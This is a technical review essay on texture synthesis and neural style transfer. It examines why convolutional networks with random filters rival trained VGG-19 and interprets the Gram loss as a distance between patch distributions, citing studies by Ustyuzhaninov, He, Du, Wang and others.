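The first row shows roughly the best that any method can do when turning a spectrogram back into sound. The random networks come very close to it for two of the three groups. Copying the originals would also earn an excellent score, so it may explain part of this result. By a separate measure of copying, the random networks with the Gram loss alone stayed closer to the originals than the earlier model did. When Antognini and colleagues added a second term to the loss to preserve rhythm, the program copied more and tended to reproduce the original exactly. They think overfitting is a greater danger with sound than with images, because a spectrogram has many more channels than a photograph and fewer positions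 to average over.

### Telling textures apart

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also tested their random filters without making any new images. They took ten patches of 300 × 300 pixels from each of ten textures and computed the Gram matrix of every patch. For two patches x and y, they defined the distance as

d(x, y) = Σ_i Σ_j (G_ij(x) − G_ij(y))² / (‖G(x)‖ ‖G(y)‖)

where ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G. They arranged the results in a ten-by-ten table, in which each cell holds the median distance between patches of one texture and patches of another. The cells on the diagonal compare patches of the same texture. With a good representation of texture, the diagonal should contain small values and the rest of the table large ones.

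Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues made one table from raw pixel values, one from VGG-19, one from 1,024 random 11 × 11 filters and one from the multi-scale network. With raw pixels, patches of the same texture were no closer than patches of different textures, as expected, since two patches of the same gravel have their stones in different places. VGG-19 separated the textures clearly, and both random networks did so about as well. The researchers took this to mean that the quality of VGG-19's textures does not come from its trained layers, and that images synthesised from random filters should be similarly good.

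The result is less impressive than it sounds because the test has only ten textures, the medians hide any overlap between individual patches, and the preprint gives no error rate. Colour may also account for much of the separation between textures. The program subtracts ImageNet's average colour rather than the patch's own, so the Gram matrix retains information about a texture's overall colour and brightness. Raw pixels are also a weak baseline. Unrectified filters would have been a better one, because they also ignore position but measure only second-order pixel statistics. If they had separated the ten textures as well, the test would have shown very little about the random networks.

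Also, a model that is good at telling textures apart may not be good at synthesizing them. DuTell and colleagues found that different statistics were best for the two tasks. The distance tables are therefore weaker evidence for the random model than the images it produces.

### The comparison with VGG-19

The main visual comparison covers 20 textures. For each, Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues show the example next to one sample each from 1,024 random 11 × 11 filters, the multi-scale network, which also has 1,024 maps, and VGG-19. They conclude that random single-layer networks surpass Portilla and Simoncelli's model, and that the multi-scale network often rivals VGG-19 and sometimes outperforms it.

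The multi-scale network did especially well on textures with very regular structure across the whole image, such as a brick wall, grids and scales. The VGG-19 model is known to reproduce such patterns poorly. Filter size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because VGG-19 features at the fourth pooling layer cover regions of 124 × 124 pixels, more than twice as wide as the largest random filters.

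These are the authors' own judgements of a modest number of images, and the preprint reports no experiment with other viewers. Later researchers have scored the model more systematically. The comparison also uses a variant of the 2015 model. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues took Gram matrices from five layers of VGG-19 and minimised the average of the five relative errors. Gatys and colleagues had first rescaled every filter to the same mean response, a step the preprint doesn't mention, and then summed errors that were scaled differently. Their full model also used more layers. The preprint doesn't compare the two versions, so it is unclear whether the changes made VGG-19's textures better or worse.

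As a more objective measure, Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues computed the VGG-19 loss for the samples from all three models. For the grids, the multi-scale samples had a lower loss than VGG-19's own samples, even though only VGG-19's samples were made by minimising that loss directly. The optimiser therefore did not find the images that best match VGG-19's statistics. VGG-19's poor grids are at least partly a failure of the search, and its features may be capable of better results.

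Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues accept that this explains part of their success. They think optimisation is more robust with a single layer because it is less likely to get stuck in a poor local minimum. But this makes the comparison with VGG-19 harder to interpret. They had suggested that random weights failed in 2015 because of the optimiser rather than the features, and the same could be true of VGG-19 wherever it does worse than the random network.

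They consider the VGG-19 loss a generally acceptable approximation of how different two textures look, except for a few very regular, man-made textures. For those, they thought the multi-scale network did better, but the loss did not reflect this. They name the wall and the grids as examples, which seems to conflict with the lower loss they report for the grids.

Other researchers sometimes summarised the result more cautiously. One reviewer of a 2017 submission to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS wrote that shallow networks with random filters work "nearly as well" as deep pretrained ones, and took this as a sign that a network's structure matters more than its training task. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment, because a single layer keeps only the sliding filters and rectification from VGG-19's structure. If structure is responsible, it must be these two features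 rather than the stack of layers or the pooling.

### The reservation about variability

A good texture model should produce samples that look like the material but differ from one another. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues say they concentrated on likeness. Their multi-scale network still produced three visibly different samples for each of three textures when started from different noise images. But they think their random networks favour similarity to the example more than VGG-19 does, and that this explains why some of their samples look better.

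"Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters" reports that some deeper random networks reconstructed the example exactly, although it doesn't show these images. In 2015, Gatys and colleagues had found that a deep random network failed to produce a texture at all. Random weights in a deep network evidently don't have to lead to that kind of failure.

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues do not regard exact reconstruction of the example as proof that the statistics are bad. Theories of texture usually describe an ideal, infinitely large image, whose averages are exact. They model the texture with the most random way of generating images that have those averages, known as the maximum entropy model. Real images are finite, and two patches of the same gravel almost never have exactly the same averages. A program that requires an exact match would therefore reject almost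 every other patch of the same material, and with enough statistics only the example itself can match.

Their remedy is to accept images that come close. A texture model then needs a distance between images and a maximum allowed distance, as well as a list of statistics. The choice of filters can now affect which near misses are accepted, and an optimiser that stops before the loss reaches zero always produces a near miss. Suppose one model measures two statistics, a and b, and another measures 10a and b. Both accept the same images if the match has to be exact. But if each model allows an error of up to 1 in each number, the first tolerates an error of 1 in a, and the second only 0.1. Similarly, models with random and trained filters might accept the same perfect matches but different near misses.

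Stopping earlier also shifts the balance, because the larger mismatch allows more variety but reduces likeness. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues did not try to find the best compromise, and their scaled loss and limit of 2,000 iterations favour a close match. They conclude that adding constraints alone is not enough. A texture model needs a distance under which images close to the example also look right to people, and finding one depends on better models of human perception.

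## The case for deep architecture without training

A single layer of random filters can make good textures, but the random-weight control that failed in 2015 used the full depth of VGG. Kun He and colleagues got that control to work in 2016. They conjecture that VGG's success comes mainly from its layered structure and much less from training. In that structure, each layer filters and rectifies the output of the one before.

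One study used VGG-19 with random weights for three tasks: reconstructing a photograph from its feature maps, synthesising textures, and transferring the style of a painting to a photograph. If the untrained network does as well as the trained one, these tasks do not need learned weights. The comparison does not test whether the tasks need depth, because both networks are equally deep.

### Balancing the layers

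He et al. drew every weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.015. Weights this small shrink the responses from layer to layer, a problem that a single-layer network doesn't have. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 maps sums 576 products. If the biases are zero, the mean squared response after rectification is about 576 × 0.015² / 2 = 0.065 times that of the previous layer, so a typical response shrinks to about a quarter of its size. Filters in later layers cover more maps and shrink the responses less, but the effect accumulates. The Gram loss depends on the fourth power of the responses, which makes the imbalance between layers far worse.

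| Layer | Typical response relative to conv1_1 | Gram loss relative to conv1_1 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 1 | 1 |
| conv2_1 | 0.06 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| conv3_1 | 0.008 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| conv4_1 | 0.0006 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |

In 2015, Gatys and colleagues simply added up the losses of the trained network's layers. With these random weights, a plain sum would give conv4_1 about a ten-trillionth of the influence of conv1_1, so the program would in effect match only the first layer or two.

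He and colleagues therefore multiply each layer's loss E_l by a layer weight μ_l, which they calculate before synthesis begins:

1/μ_l = (1/WHC) |Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k ∂E_l/∂x_ijk|

Here x_ijk is the value of one pixel in one colour channel, and W, H and C are the image's width, height and number of colour channels. The derivatives are calculated at the example image, using an imaginary target in which all the layer's responses are zero. This gives roughly the largest derivatives the layer can produce.

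The formula equalises the average effect of each layer's loss on the pixels. A layer with an average derivative of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000, and one with an average of 0.1 gets a weight of 10. The balance is only approximate, partly because positive and negative derivatives can cancel in the sum.

Researchers choose layer weights for trained networks too. De Paolis and colleagues, who used only trained networks, also departed from the 2015 weighting.

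### Textures layer by layer

Kun He and colleagues synthesised five photographed textures (camouflage, cargo, floors, flowers and leaves) and Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. They began by matching conv1_1 alone and then added the first layer of each later block.

| Layers matched | Statistics in total | Receptive field of the last layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 2,080 | 3 × 3 pixels | Very local structure |
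| + conv2_1 | 10,336 | 10 × 10 | Larger arrangements of that structure |
| + conv3_1 | 43,232 | 24 × 24 | High quality |
| + conv4_1 | 174,560 | 68 × 68 | Slightly better on natural textures |

They judged the best results almost indistinguishable from both the originals and the trained network's textures, but reported that trained VGG did slightly better on neatly arranged patterns, such as the cargo.

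Textures from random-weight networks improve as layers are added, much as they did when Gatys et al. added layers of a trained network, so learning can't be the whole explanation. He et al. credit the nonlinear hierarchy, but receptive fields and the number of statistics also grow with depth, and their experiment doesn't separate these effects. The single-layer results of Ustyuzhaninov et al. are evidence against crediting the hierarchy, since one rectification was enough when the filters were large and numerous.

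The reconstruction experiments show a different advantage of random weights. The task was to recover a photograph from one layer's feature maps, with their positions intact. From conv5_1, the random network produced a better picture within 100 iterations than trained VGG did after 2,000, and running trained VGG for 4,000 made no difference. From pool5, trained VGG rarely recovered even the contours.

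Random weights evidently don't make a deep network hard to optimise. They also preserve more of the image than trained weights do, probably because training for object recognition makes a network discard details that don't help identify the object. Random features aren't necessarily better for textures, though, because a texture model should discard the exact layout.

### How far the network is untrained

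He and colleagues built a "stacked" network one layer at a time. For each layer, they drew several sets of random weights, used each set to reconstruct a reference photograph of a monkey, and kept the set with the smallest error. They then fixed that layer and went on to the next.

One reviewer of the paper by He and colleagues did not see how the resulting network still counted as random. In *How Much Deep Learning does Neural Style Transfer Really Need?* (2020), Du called the procedure a very weak form of layer-by-layer training. Wang and colleagues considered the comparison with trained VGG unfair because, they said, the target image helps to choose the weights. That seems to overstate the problem, because He and colleagues chose the weights using a single photograph of a monkey, which was not one of the textures. They also report that other reference images gave similar results.

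Selecting among sets of random weights can't have taught the network much. He et al. say only that they drew "several" sets per layer. If they drew eight, choosing the best amounts to three yes-or-no decisions per layer, or 48 for all 16 convolutional layers, which contain about 20 million weights. Even a thousand sets per layer would amount to only about 160 decisions, far too few to describe what fur or foliage looks like. The selection could be enough to avoid bad draws, such as a layer in which many filters hardly ever respond.

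He and colleagues also compared the stacked network with a purely random VGG, but only on reconstruction. For a photograph of a girl, both had lower errors than trained VGG, and the stacked network was slightly better and more consistent than the purely random one. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, they describe the benefit of selection as "slightly better results". But they used the stacked network for all their textures, so the paper has no direct evidence of how well a purely random VGG synthesizes textures, which is the one comparison that would have answered the critics. I expect the difference between the two networks to be small, given how little the selection can do.

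### Why the 2015 control failed

Kun He and colleagues suspect badly scaled layer weights, whereas Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues suspect that the optimiser stopped too early. The second explanation is somewhat more credible because Gatys and Bethge, who worked on the original experiment, helped to propose it.

Weak responses could cause both problems. They make the derivatives small, so the optimiser may stop early, and if they weaken from layer to layer, the deep layers lose their influence. Multiplying the whole loss by a large number, as Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues did for their single-layer networks, prevents early stopping but doesn't change the balance between layers. With weights as small as those of He and colleagues, a deep network would still match little beyond conv1_1, and that layer alone produces little more than noise even when its filters are trained.

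The layer weights of He and colleagues correct both problems. They balance the layers and, in the calculation above, bring each layer's average derivative to about one, far above the default stopping threshold of SciPy's optimiser. Either correction could therefore explain their network's success.

Their description of the failed 2015 images as white noise, if meant literally, is weak evidence that the optimiser stopped early. Stopping immediately would leave the starting noise unchanged, whereas matching conv1_1 would at least give it the example's colours. But the description may just be a loose way of saying that the images had no structure.

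Both explanations also assume that the random network's responses were weak or unbalanced. If Gatys and colleagues rescaled the random filters as they had the trained ones, the layers would have had responses of similar strength, and the failure would need another explanation. A reviewer of the paper by He and colleagues suggested this kind of rescaling as a simpler remedy, since it makes the initial size of the weights irrelevant.

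The same reviewer asked for runs with deliberately worse scaling, to see how the results deteriorate. The main text of the published paper has no such experiment. Du varied the size of random weights, but for style transfer. Style transfer changes a photograph until its Gram matrices match those of a painting, while a second loss or the starting image preserves the photograph's layout.

Results from style transfer only partly carry over to texture synthesis. Du started from the photograph and found that removing the content loss made no visible difference. The photograph already contains the objects and edges, so the program only has to restyle them. Texture synthesis starts from noise and has to create every structure, so a network that is good enough for style transfer may still fail at it.

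Du used the Gram matrices of the first five convolutional layers in the VGG-19 architecture, gave them equal weight, and judged the images by eye. The last column of the table below gives the factor by which a typical response changes from one layer to the next. The calculation uses 64 input maps and leaves out the bias of 0.5 that Du added to every filter.

| Random weights | Du's judgement | Change per layer |
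|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.015 | Worse than 0.15 | × 0.25 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.15 | Best Gaussian | × 2.5 |
| Uniform from −0.1 to 0.1 | Best continuous distribution | × 0.98 |
| Uniform from −0.5 to 0.5 | Worse than ±0.1 | × 4.9 |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | Worse than ±0.1 | × 9.8 |
| Either −0.1 or 0.1 | As good as the best uniform, or slightly better | × 1.7 |
| Either −0.2 or 0.2 | Worse than ±0.1 | × 3.4 |
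| Either −0.4 or 0.4 | Worse than ±0.1 | × 6.8 |

The weights that worked best keep the responses at roughly the same strength from layer to layer, which supports the view that scaling matters. Early stopping can't easily explain why large weights did worse, because stronger responses produce larger derivatives. An imbalance between layers can explain it, since the deepest layer would then dominate the loss. The optimisation may also have become unstable. Du reports that a few percent of runs diverged and had to be restarted with new filters, which is a very mild form of selection.

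Du concluded from these comparisons that uniform weights are better than Gaussian ones. But the best uniform distribution has a standard deviation of 0.058, while the two Gaussians shown have standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.15. The size of the weights may explain the difference in results, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.06 would have been a fairer comparison.

Wang and colleagues set the filter weights of their random VGG using the defaults of the software library PyTorch, which choose the size of the weights so that responses keep roughly the same strength through the network. They gave equal weight to all the layers they used, and style transfer still worked about as well as with trained VGG. Special layer weights therefore seem unnecessary if the filter weights have a suitable size.

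The failed control was therefore a poor basis for calling trained features crucial. Bad scaling would have been enough to make it fail, but Gatys and colleagues don't report how they drew and rescaled the weights, so we can't tell whether it did. A direct test would run a VGG with purely random weights on the same textures, with and without balanced layers, and with and without a multiplied loss.

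### Residual connections

If architecture matters more than training, untrained networks with different architectures should give different results. In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested this in style transfer with VGG-19 and ResNet-50. ResNet has residual connections, which add the input F of a block of layers to the block's own result R(F):

output = ReLU(R(F) + F)

With random weights, VGG transferred style well, while ResNet failed completely. Neither network had been trained, so training can't explain the gap. ResNet did better when trained, but it still transferred mostly colours and left the images noisy.

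Wang and colleagues then changed the random ResNet step by step. Removing all the residual connections improved its results drastically. Making it more like VGG, with smaller filters, simpler blocks and added pooling, improved them a little further. When they put residual connections back into this VGG-like network, it produced the worst images in the comparison. This is good evidence that the connections cause most of the problem, since removing them improved the results and restoring them made the results worse.

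To find out why, Wang and colleagues measured the responses of the random networks to ten paintings. In the networks with residual connections, the largest responses grew with depth, and a few feature maps came to dominate each layer. The rectified input F is never negative, so a large response grows further whenever R(F) is positive. Only a large negative R(F) can bring it down, and they suspect that producing a large negative value in one map tends to create a large positive value in another.

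Such peaks distort the Gram loss because it squares the errors. An entry of 100 that is off by 10% adds 100 to the loss, while an entry of 1 that is off by 100% adds only 1. The program therefore mainly matches a few strong patterns and matches the rest poorly. Bad scaling between layers has a similar effect, but a whole layer dominates the loss instead of a few maps.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose smoothing the responses before computing the losses. They apply a softmax, which replaces each response with its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials of all responses in the layer. This leaves the network itself unchanged. They tested the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where 30 people per comparison chose the image that looked more like the painting.

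| Comparison | Preference with random weights | Preference with trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ResNet over standard ResNet | 84.3% | 83.0% |
| Smoothed VGG over standard VGG | 55.7% | 51.7% |
| Smoothed ResNet over standard VGG | 76.7% | 66.7% |

The remedy clearly works for ResNet and makes little difference to VGG, as one would expect if VGG has few peaks. Whether it works by removing peaks is less clear. Wang and colleagues mention that multiplying the responses by a small constant, below 0.1, had a similar effect. Such scaling leaves every peak just as large relative to the other responses, but it changes the size of the losses and the balance between the style loss and the loss that preserves the photograph's layout. Their measure of concentration can't separate the effect of removing peaks from the effect of scaling, because it also depends on the overall size of the responses.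 Part of ResNet's problem may therefore be another case of bad scaling.

Wang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than learned weights for style transfer. Their user study supports the claim that architecture matters, but it didn't ask people to compare a random network with a trained one, so the evidence for that comparison is the example images. Other researchers, however, had improved ResNet's style transfer by training it on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to mislead a network. Wang and colleagues reply that random VGG does well without such training. This shows that VGG doesn't need it, but a different kind of training can evidently make up for some of ResNet's weakness.

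Wang and colleagues show only one synthesised texture, generated from a random starting image. Smoothing gave the texture a greater variety of small and large patterns. This suggests that residual connections also harm texture synthesis, although a single example is very weak evidence.

Features that help a network recognise objects can evidently make its Gram matrices worse. Wang and colleagues tried a variation of ResNet in which the connection carries F from before the previous block's final rectification, so F can also be negative and peaks should grow less. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 62%.

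### Removing training, then depth

Du's study examines the architecture more thoroughly, beginning with the weights. Besides drawing new weights, Du randomly shuffled the trained ones, which destroys the learned filters but keeps the same values. The shuffled network still transferred style, and Du thought the best uniform weights arguably did better.

A reviewer of He and colleagues had asked whether trained VGG is slightly better because of what it learned or only because its weights have a more suitable distribution. Du's experiments help answer this. Shuffling the trained weights kept their distribution, but that distribution didn't improve the results. Du also replaced every trained weight with either −0.1 or 0.1, depending on whether it was above or below its layer's average. The results were visibly better than with random weights of −0.1 and 0.1. Both networks contain only these two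 numbers, so the advantage must come mostly from how training arranged them. Du accepts that training still provides something that random weights don't.

Next, Du removed parts of the random network. Removing rectification changed the results very visibly, but removing pooling hardly mattered. Keeping 64 maps in every layer, instead of doubling the number after pooling, made even less difference. Filters of 2 × 2 pixels worked as well as 3 × 3 filters, and none of the hand-designed filters Du tried did better than random ones. Most of the details that distinguish VGG from other networks therefore seem unimportant for style transfer.

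Finally, Du replaced the deep network with a single layer of random filters followed by rectification, applied to five versions of the image. These versions form a Gaussian pyramid, in which the first is the original and each of the others is a blurred and shrunken copy of the one before. Each version has its own Gram matrix. A small filter covers a larger part of the scene in a smaller copy, so the pyramid captures large structures without stacking layers. The multi-scale network of Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues does much the same by enlarging the filters instead of shrinking the image.

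Du found that the pyramid can replace the deep network "to a certain extent" and repeated the comparisons on ten more pairs of images. That wording allows that depth may contribute something, and all the judgements are Du's own. Still, the pyramid has only one rectification between the image and each Gram matrix, so its results count against the claim that texture synthesis depends mainly on a deep nonlinear hierarchy. Depth lets small filters cover large regions, but shrinking the image can do that too.

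## The case that small patches are what matters

VGG with random weights, a single layer of random filters and Du's pyramid of shrunken copies all slide rectified filters over an image and average over positions. The result depends only on the image's patch distribution, meaning which patches (small windows of pixels) it contains and how often each occurs, regardless of position.

This suggests that random filters work because matching their correlations gives the new image roughly the same patches as the example, in roughly the same proportions. That may be enough to make it look like the same material. If so, synthesizing good textures requires only filters that can tell patches apart, not training or a particular network. The mathematics supports most of this explanation, but the Gram matrix misses one property of the patch distribution.

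### The Gram loss as a distance between patch distributions

Write p_m for the patch at position m in the example, p̂_m for the patch at position m in the new image, and f(p) for the list of N rectified responses to a patch p. Multiplying out the squared difference between the two Gram matrices gives the squared entries of Ĝ, plus the squared entries of G, minus twice the products of matching entries. The sum of those products is

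Σ_i Σ_j Ĝ_ij G_ij = (1/M²) Σ_m Σ_n Σ_i Σ_j F̂_im F̂_jm F_in F_jn = (1/M²) Σ_m Σ_n (f(p̂_m) · f(p_n))²

where the dot means multiplying the two lists filter by filter and adding up the results. The square appears because the sum over i and the sum over j are the same sum. The other two parts expand in the same way, so the whole loss is

E = (1/M²) Σ_m Σ_n [ (f(p̂_m) · f(p̂_n))² + (f(p_m) · f(p_n))² − 2 (f(p̂_m) · f(p_n))² ]

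The worked example with two filters and four positions confirms this. The squared products add up to 31 within the new image, 37 within the example image and 33 between the two, which gives the same loss as before, (31 + 37 − 2 × 33)/16 = 0.125.

The filters now appear only inside a measure of similarity between two patches, k(p, q) = (f(p) · f(q))². The loss is the average similarity within the new image, plus the average similarity within the example, minus twice the average similarity between them. Statisticians call this quantity the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the similarity function its kernel. Li, Wang and colleagues derived this form of the Gram loss in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017) to explain why Gram matrices capture the style of a painting. Computing the loss this way for a 256 × 256 image would require comparing about four billion pairs of patches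 for each average, so using Gram matrices is much more efficient.

If the loss is a distance between distributions, other distances should work too. Li and colleagues tried several for style transfer with a trained VGG-19, and all gave reasonable results. One used the plain product f(p) · f(q) as its kernel, which amounts to matching only the average response of each feature map. Its images were comparable to those from the Gram loss, although the strokes from the upper layers were thicker. They concluded that style transfer doesn't need the products between feature maps.

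The derivation holds for any filters, including trained ones, so it isn't by itself an argument for random weights. For a deep layer, the "patch" is the receptive field, which is 124 pixels wide at VGG-19's fourth pooling layer. Any statistic averaged over an image describes its patches if the patches can be that large. The interesting claim is that small patches are enough, and that a generic similarity between them works about as well as a learned one.

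### Very many random filters

For random filters, the similarity between patches has a simple limit. Suppose that every weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one, and that the filters have no bias. As the number of filters grows, f(p) · f(q)/N settles down to the average product of the two responses over all possible filters. Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out this average while looking for kernels that imitate large neural networks:

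κ(p, q) = |p| |q| (sin t + (π − t) cos t) / (2π)

They call twice this quantity the arc-cosine kernel. |p| is the length of the patch, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and t is the angle in radians between the two patches, treated as lists of pixel values. An angle of zero means the patches show the same pattern, possibly at different strengths.

| Angle t | Relation between the patches | κ for patches of length 1 | κ² relative to t = 0 |
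|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Same pattern | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 90° | Unrelated patterns | 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 | 0.10 |
| 180° | One is the negative of the other | 0 | 0 |

These values are easy to check. At 0° both responses are the same, and rectification removes half of them, so the average of their product is half of what it would be without rectification. At 90° the two responses are independent, and the average of each is 1/√(2π). At 180° one response is negative whenever the other is positive, so rectification always sets at least one of them to zero. (Without rectification the average would be |p| |q| cos t, and its square can't distinguish a patch from its negative, a weakness of squared kernels that *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) points out.)

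The Gram loss uses the square of f(p) · f(q), so when divided by N² it tends to the squared MMD between the two patch distributions with the kernel κ². The division does not change the relative loss that Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues minimised.

This largely explains why random filters work. Each filter measures something arbitrary, but together they measure a fixed similarity between patches, which falls steadily as the patterns diverge. This similarity can be obtained without photographs. For two identical patches, the typical error in the average is about 12% with 363 filters, 7% with 1,024 and 4% with 3,267, so different random draws of this size should define much the same loss.

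Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues drew their weights from a uniform distribution, but this should matter little. The response to an 11 × 11 colour patch is a sum of 363 products, which is close to Gaussian unless a few pixels dominate the patch. In their multi-scale network, the program adds the similarities for all eight window sizes before squaring, so two positions count as most similar when their surroundings match at every size.

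An experiment in medical imaging supports the prediction that the particular draw of random weights hardly matters. *Untrained Perceptual Loss for image denoising of line-like structures in MR images* (2024) describes a denoising program trained with a loss from a small random network. Across five draws, a standard measure of image quality ranged only from 41.2 to 41.4 decibels on scans of blood vessels. The initialisation method mattered more. On these scans, a plain uniform distribution did clearly worse than the other methods, but one scaled to the size of the network did well, so the scale or centre of the weights is a more likely cause of the poor results than the shape of the distribution.

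### The blind spot for contrast

κ² contains the factor |p|², and this limits what the Gram matrix can fix. Without biases, doubling the contrast of a patch doubles every response and quadruples every product. ("Contrast" here means the length |p| after subtracting the average colour of ImageNet, so a plain patch of strong red also has high contrast.) One patch at contrast 2 therefore contributes exactly as much to every statistic as four patches with the same pattern at contrast 1.

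Suppose every patch in one collection shows the same diagonal edge at contrast 1. In another collection, a quarter of the patches show this edge at contrast 2, and the rest are blank. The blank patches contribute nothing to the Gram matrix, and the others contribute 2² × 1/4 = 1, the same as in the first collection. The two collections therefore have the same Gram matrix, however many filters the network has, although their distributions are very different.

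A patch's shape here means its pattern, regardless of its strength. An exact match in the limit completely determines how contrast energy (squared contrast) is spread over the possible shapes, because κ² for patches of length 1 is a power series in cos t whose coefficients are all positive. But it doesn't determine whether a given shape gets its energy from many faint patches or a few strong ones. The arc-cosine kernel has a similar limitation. *Deep Neural Networks as Point Estimates for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2021) notes that every function the kernel can represent is the input's length times some function of the input's direction.

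The blind spot is smaller for images than for arbitrary collections of patches, because patches in an image overlap. If a texture fills only part of an image at double contrast, the windows along its boundary contain partly blank shapes that the example lacks. However, these windows may contribute only a small share of the energy. If a 256 × 256 image is blank except for a textured square of 128 × 128 pixels, and the filters are 11 × 11, about 85% of the energy comes from windows entirely inside the square, and their shapes can all match those in the example. The limited range of pixel values prevents some of these trades of area for contrast, since doubling the contrast of a strongly coloured patch may push its pixels out of range.

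Comparing histograms of patch contrast in the example and the finished texture would show how often synthesis goes wrong in this way. Adding a random bias to each filter would remove the ambiguity. This is equivalent to appending one pixel with a constant value to every patch, so patches with the same pattern but different contrasts would no longer point in the same direction.

### How small patches carry large structure

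Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues found structures in their textures that extended far beyond the 11 pixels of a single filter. Small patches could still explain these structures, because overlapping patches constrain one another. For example, a row of pixels that repeats 0 0 1 1 contains only the three-pixel windows 001, 011, 110 and 100. The last two pixels of each window must be the first two of the next, so 001 can only lead to 011, then 110, 100 and 001 again. Any row made of these windows alone, however long, therefore repeats the same pattern throughout.

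The windows no longer determine the whole row when one of them can be followed by different windows. If the row repeats 0 0 0 0 1, two fifths of its windows are 000, and 001, 010 and 100 make up a fifth each. After 000, the next window can be either 000 or 001. A row in which the gaps between the ones alternate between two zeros and six zeros has the same windows in the same proportions, but its spacing is irregular. Matching small patches can therefore continue an edge or a fine grid over any distance, but it can't determine the width of a plain area wider than the patches.

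This fits the multi-scale network's success with brick walls. An 11-pixel window in the middle of a plain brick contains no information about the distance to the mortar, but a 55-pixel window may reach it. The patch view therefore predicts that larger filters should help most with widely spaced, regular structures.

In a two-dimensional image the constraints are much stronger, because each window has neighbours on all sides. *Reconstruction of graph colourings* (Demidovich, Panichkin and Zhukovskii, 2023) studies how large the windows must be to determine a whole picture of randomly coloured squares. For an n × n picture with r colours, windows of k × k squares are almost always enough if k is slightly more than √(2 log_r n) + 1/2, and almost never enough if k is slightly less than √(2 log_r n). The result is exact only as n grows without limit. For a black-and-white picture of 256 × 256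 squares, the square root is 4, which suggests that windows of about 5 × 5 are enough.

Their reconstruction algorithm starts with one window and adds others that share all but one row or column with a window already in place. Two neighbouring 5 × 5 windows share 20 squares, which can have about a million patterns, while the picture has only about 64,000 windows, so some wrong window fits by chance in roughly 6% of cases. When necessary, the algorithm looks several windows ahead and rejects windows that lead to a dead end.

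In a single row, two stretches can swap places if the short pieces at their ends match. Demidovich and colleagues point out that in a picture the whole frame around a region has to match, which almost never happens by chance in random noise. A texture repeats much more, so regions with similar frames are common. New samples are possible only because the program can rearrange these regions. The theorem also assumes an exact match, whereas texture synthesis accepts small errors in every patch, which leaves considerably more freedom to rearrange.

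### A theorem for random networks

The closest published theorem to the patch view concerns perceptual losses, which measure how different two images look by comparing their features in a network. In *Understanding and Simplifying Perceptual Distances*, Amir and Weiss (2021) analysed a perceptual loss that uses a simple random network. Its first layer has filters of P × P pixels. Later layers have 1 × 1 filters, which combine the feature maps at a single position, so each response depends on just one P × P patch however many layers there are. Every layer ends with rectification, and the network finally averages each feature map over windows of W × W positions.

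According to the theorem, with infinitely many feature maps, the squared distance between the averaged features of two images equals the squared MMD between their patch distributions, computed for each window and then averaged. The proof is to expand the squared distance between two window averages of f(p), which gives the three sums of an MMD with f(p) · f(q) as the kernel. In an infinitely wide random network, this kernel is the arc-cosine kernel, applied once per layer.

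The result requires Gaussian weights with a particular variance, zero biases, and a network that divides the responses at each position by their overall length. Without that division, the kernel depends on the contrast of the patches as well as their shapes, as it does in the Gram loss. Amir and Weiss describe the normalized kernel as a decreasing function of the distance between two patches.

More precisely, it depends on the distance between the patches after rescaling them to the same length. Without biases, a faint edge and a strong edge of the same shape produce identical normalised features. Amir and Weiss conclude that an image with zero loss has the same patch distribution as its target, assuming a kernel that can distinguish any two distributions. That assumption can't hold for raw patches here because the normalised features don't depend on contrast, so the conclusion is justified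 only for distributions of patch shapes.

The theorem also doesn't cover texture synthesis as it stands, because the setting differs from whole-image Gram matching in several ways.

| | Amir and Weiss | Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each comparison | Windows of 32 × 32 positions | The whole image |
| Averaged quantity | Responses | Products of two responses |
| Similarity between patches | The network's kernel | The square of the kernel |
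| Effect of patch contrast | None, after normalisation | Weight grows with its square |
| Patch size | 3 × 3 | 11 × 11, or 3 × 3 to 55 × 55 |

The windows make the largest difference. Amir and Weiss place them 16 positions apart, so a 128 × 128 image has 49 overlapping windows. Each has its own patch distribution, so the loss preserves the rough layout of the image. This is useful for sharpening a blurred photograph of a face, where the eyes should stay in place, but the stones in a new sample of gravel should be able to appear in different places. A single window covering the whole image would remove this restriction, and the loss would then match the average response of each feature map, much like the reduced model with 1,024 averages that Gatys and colleagues tried in 2015.

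Amir and Weiss note that a similar result holds for trained weights and finitely many filters, but with a learned kernel. This kernel may fail to distinguish some distributions, but it may also give more weight to differences that people notice. The patch view and the case for trained features are therefore compatible in principle, though they differ on how much a learned similarity improves on a generic one.

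### Human judgements of similarity

One way to compare learned and generic similarities is to check them against human judgements. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 of these judgements in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. In their main test, people saw an image of 64 × 64 pixels and two altered versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. A similarity measure also picks one of the two versions, and its score is the percentage of human choices it matches. Guessing would score 50%.

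| Measure | Artificial distortions | Outputs of real algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel difference (L2) | 68.9 | 60.3 |
| FSIMc, a hand-designed measure | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| Network with random Gaussian weights | 70.6 | 61.1 |
| Network with stacked k-means filters | 74.8 | 62.5 |
| Trained VGG | 75.7 | 62.6 |
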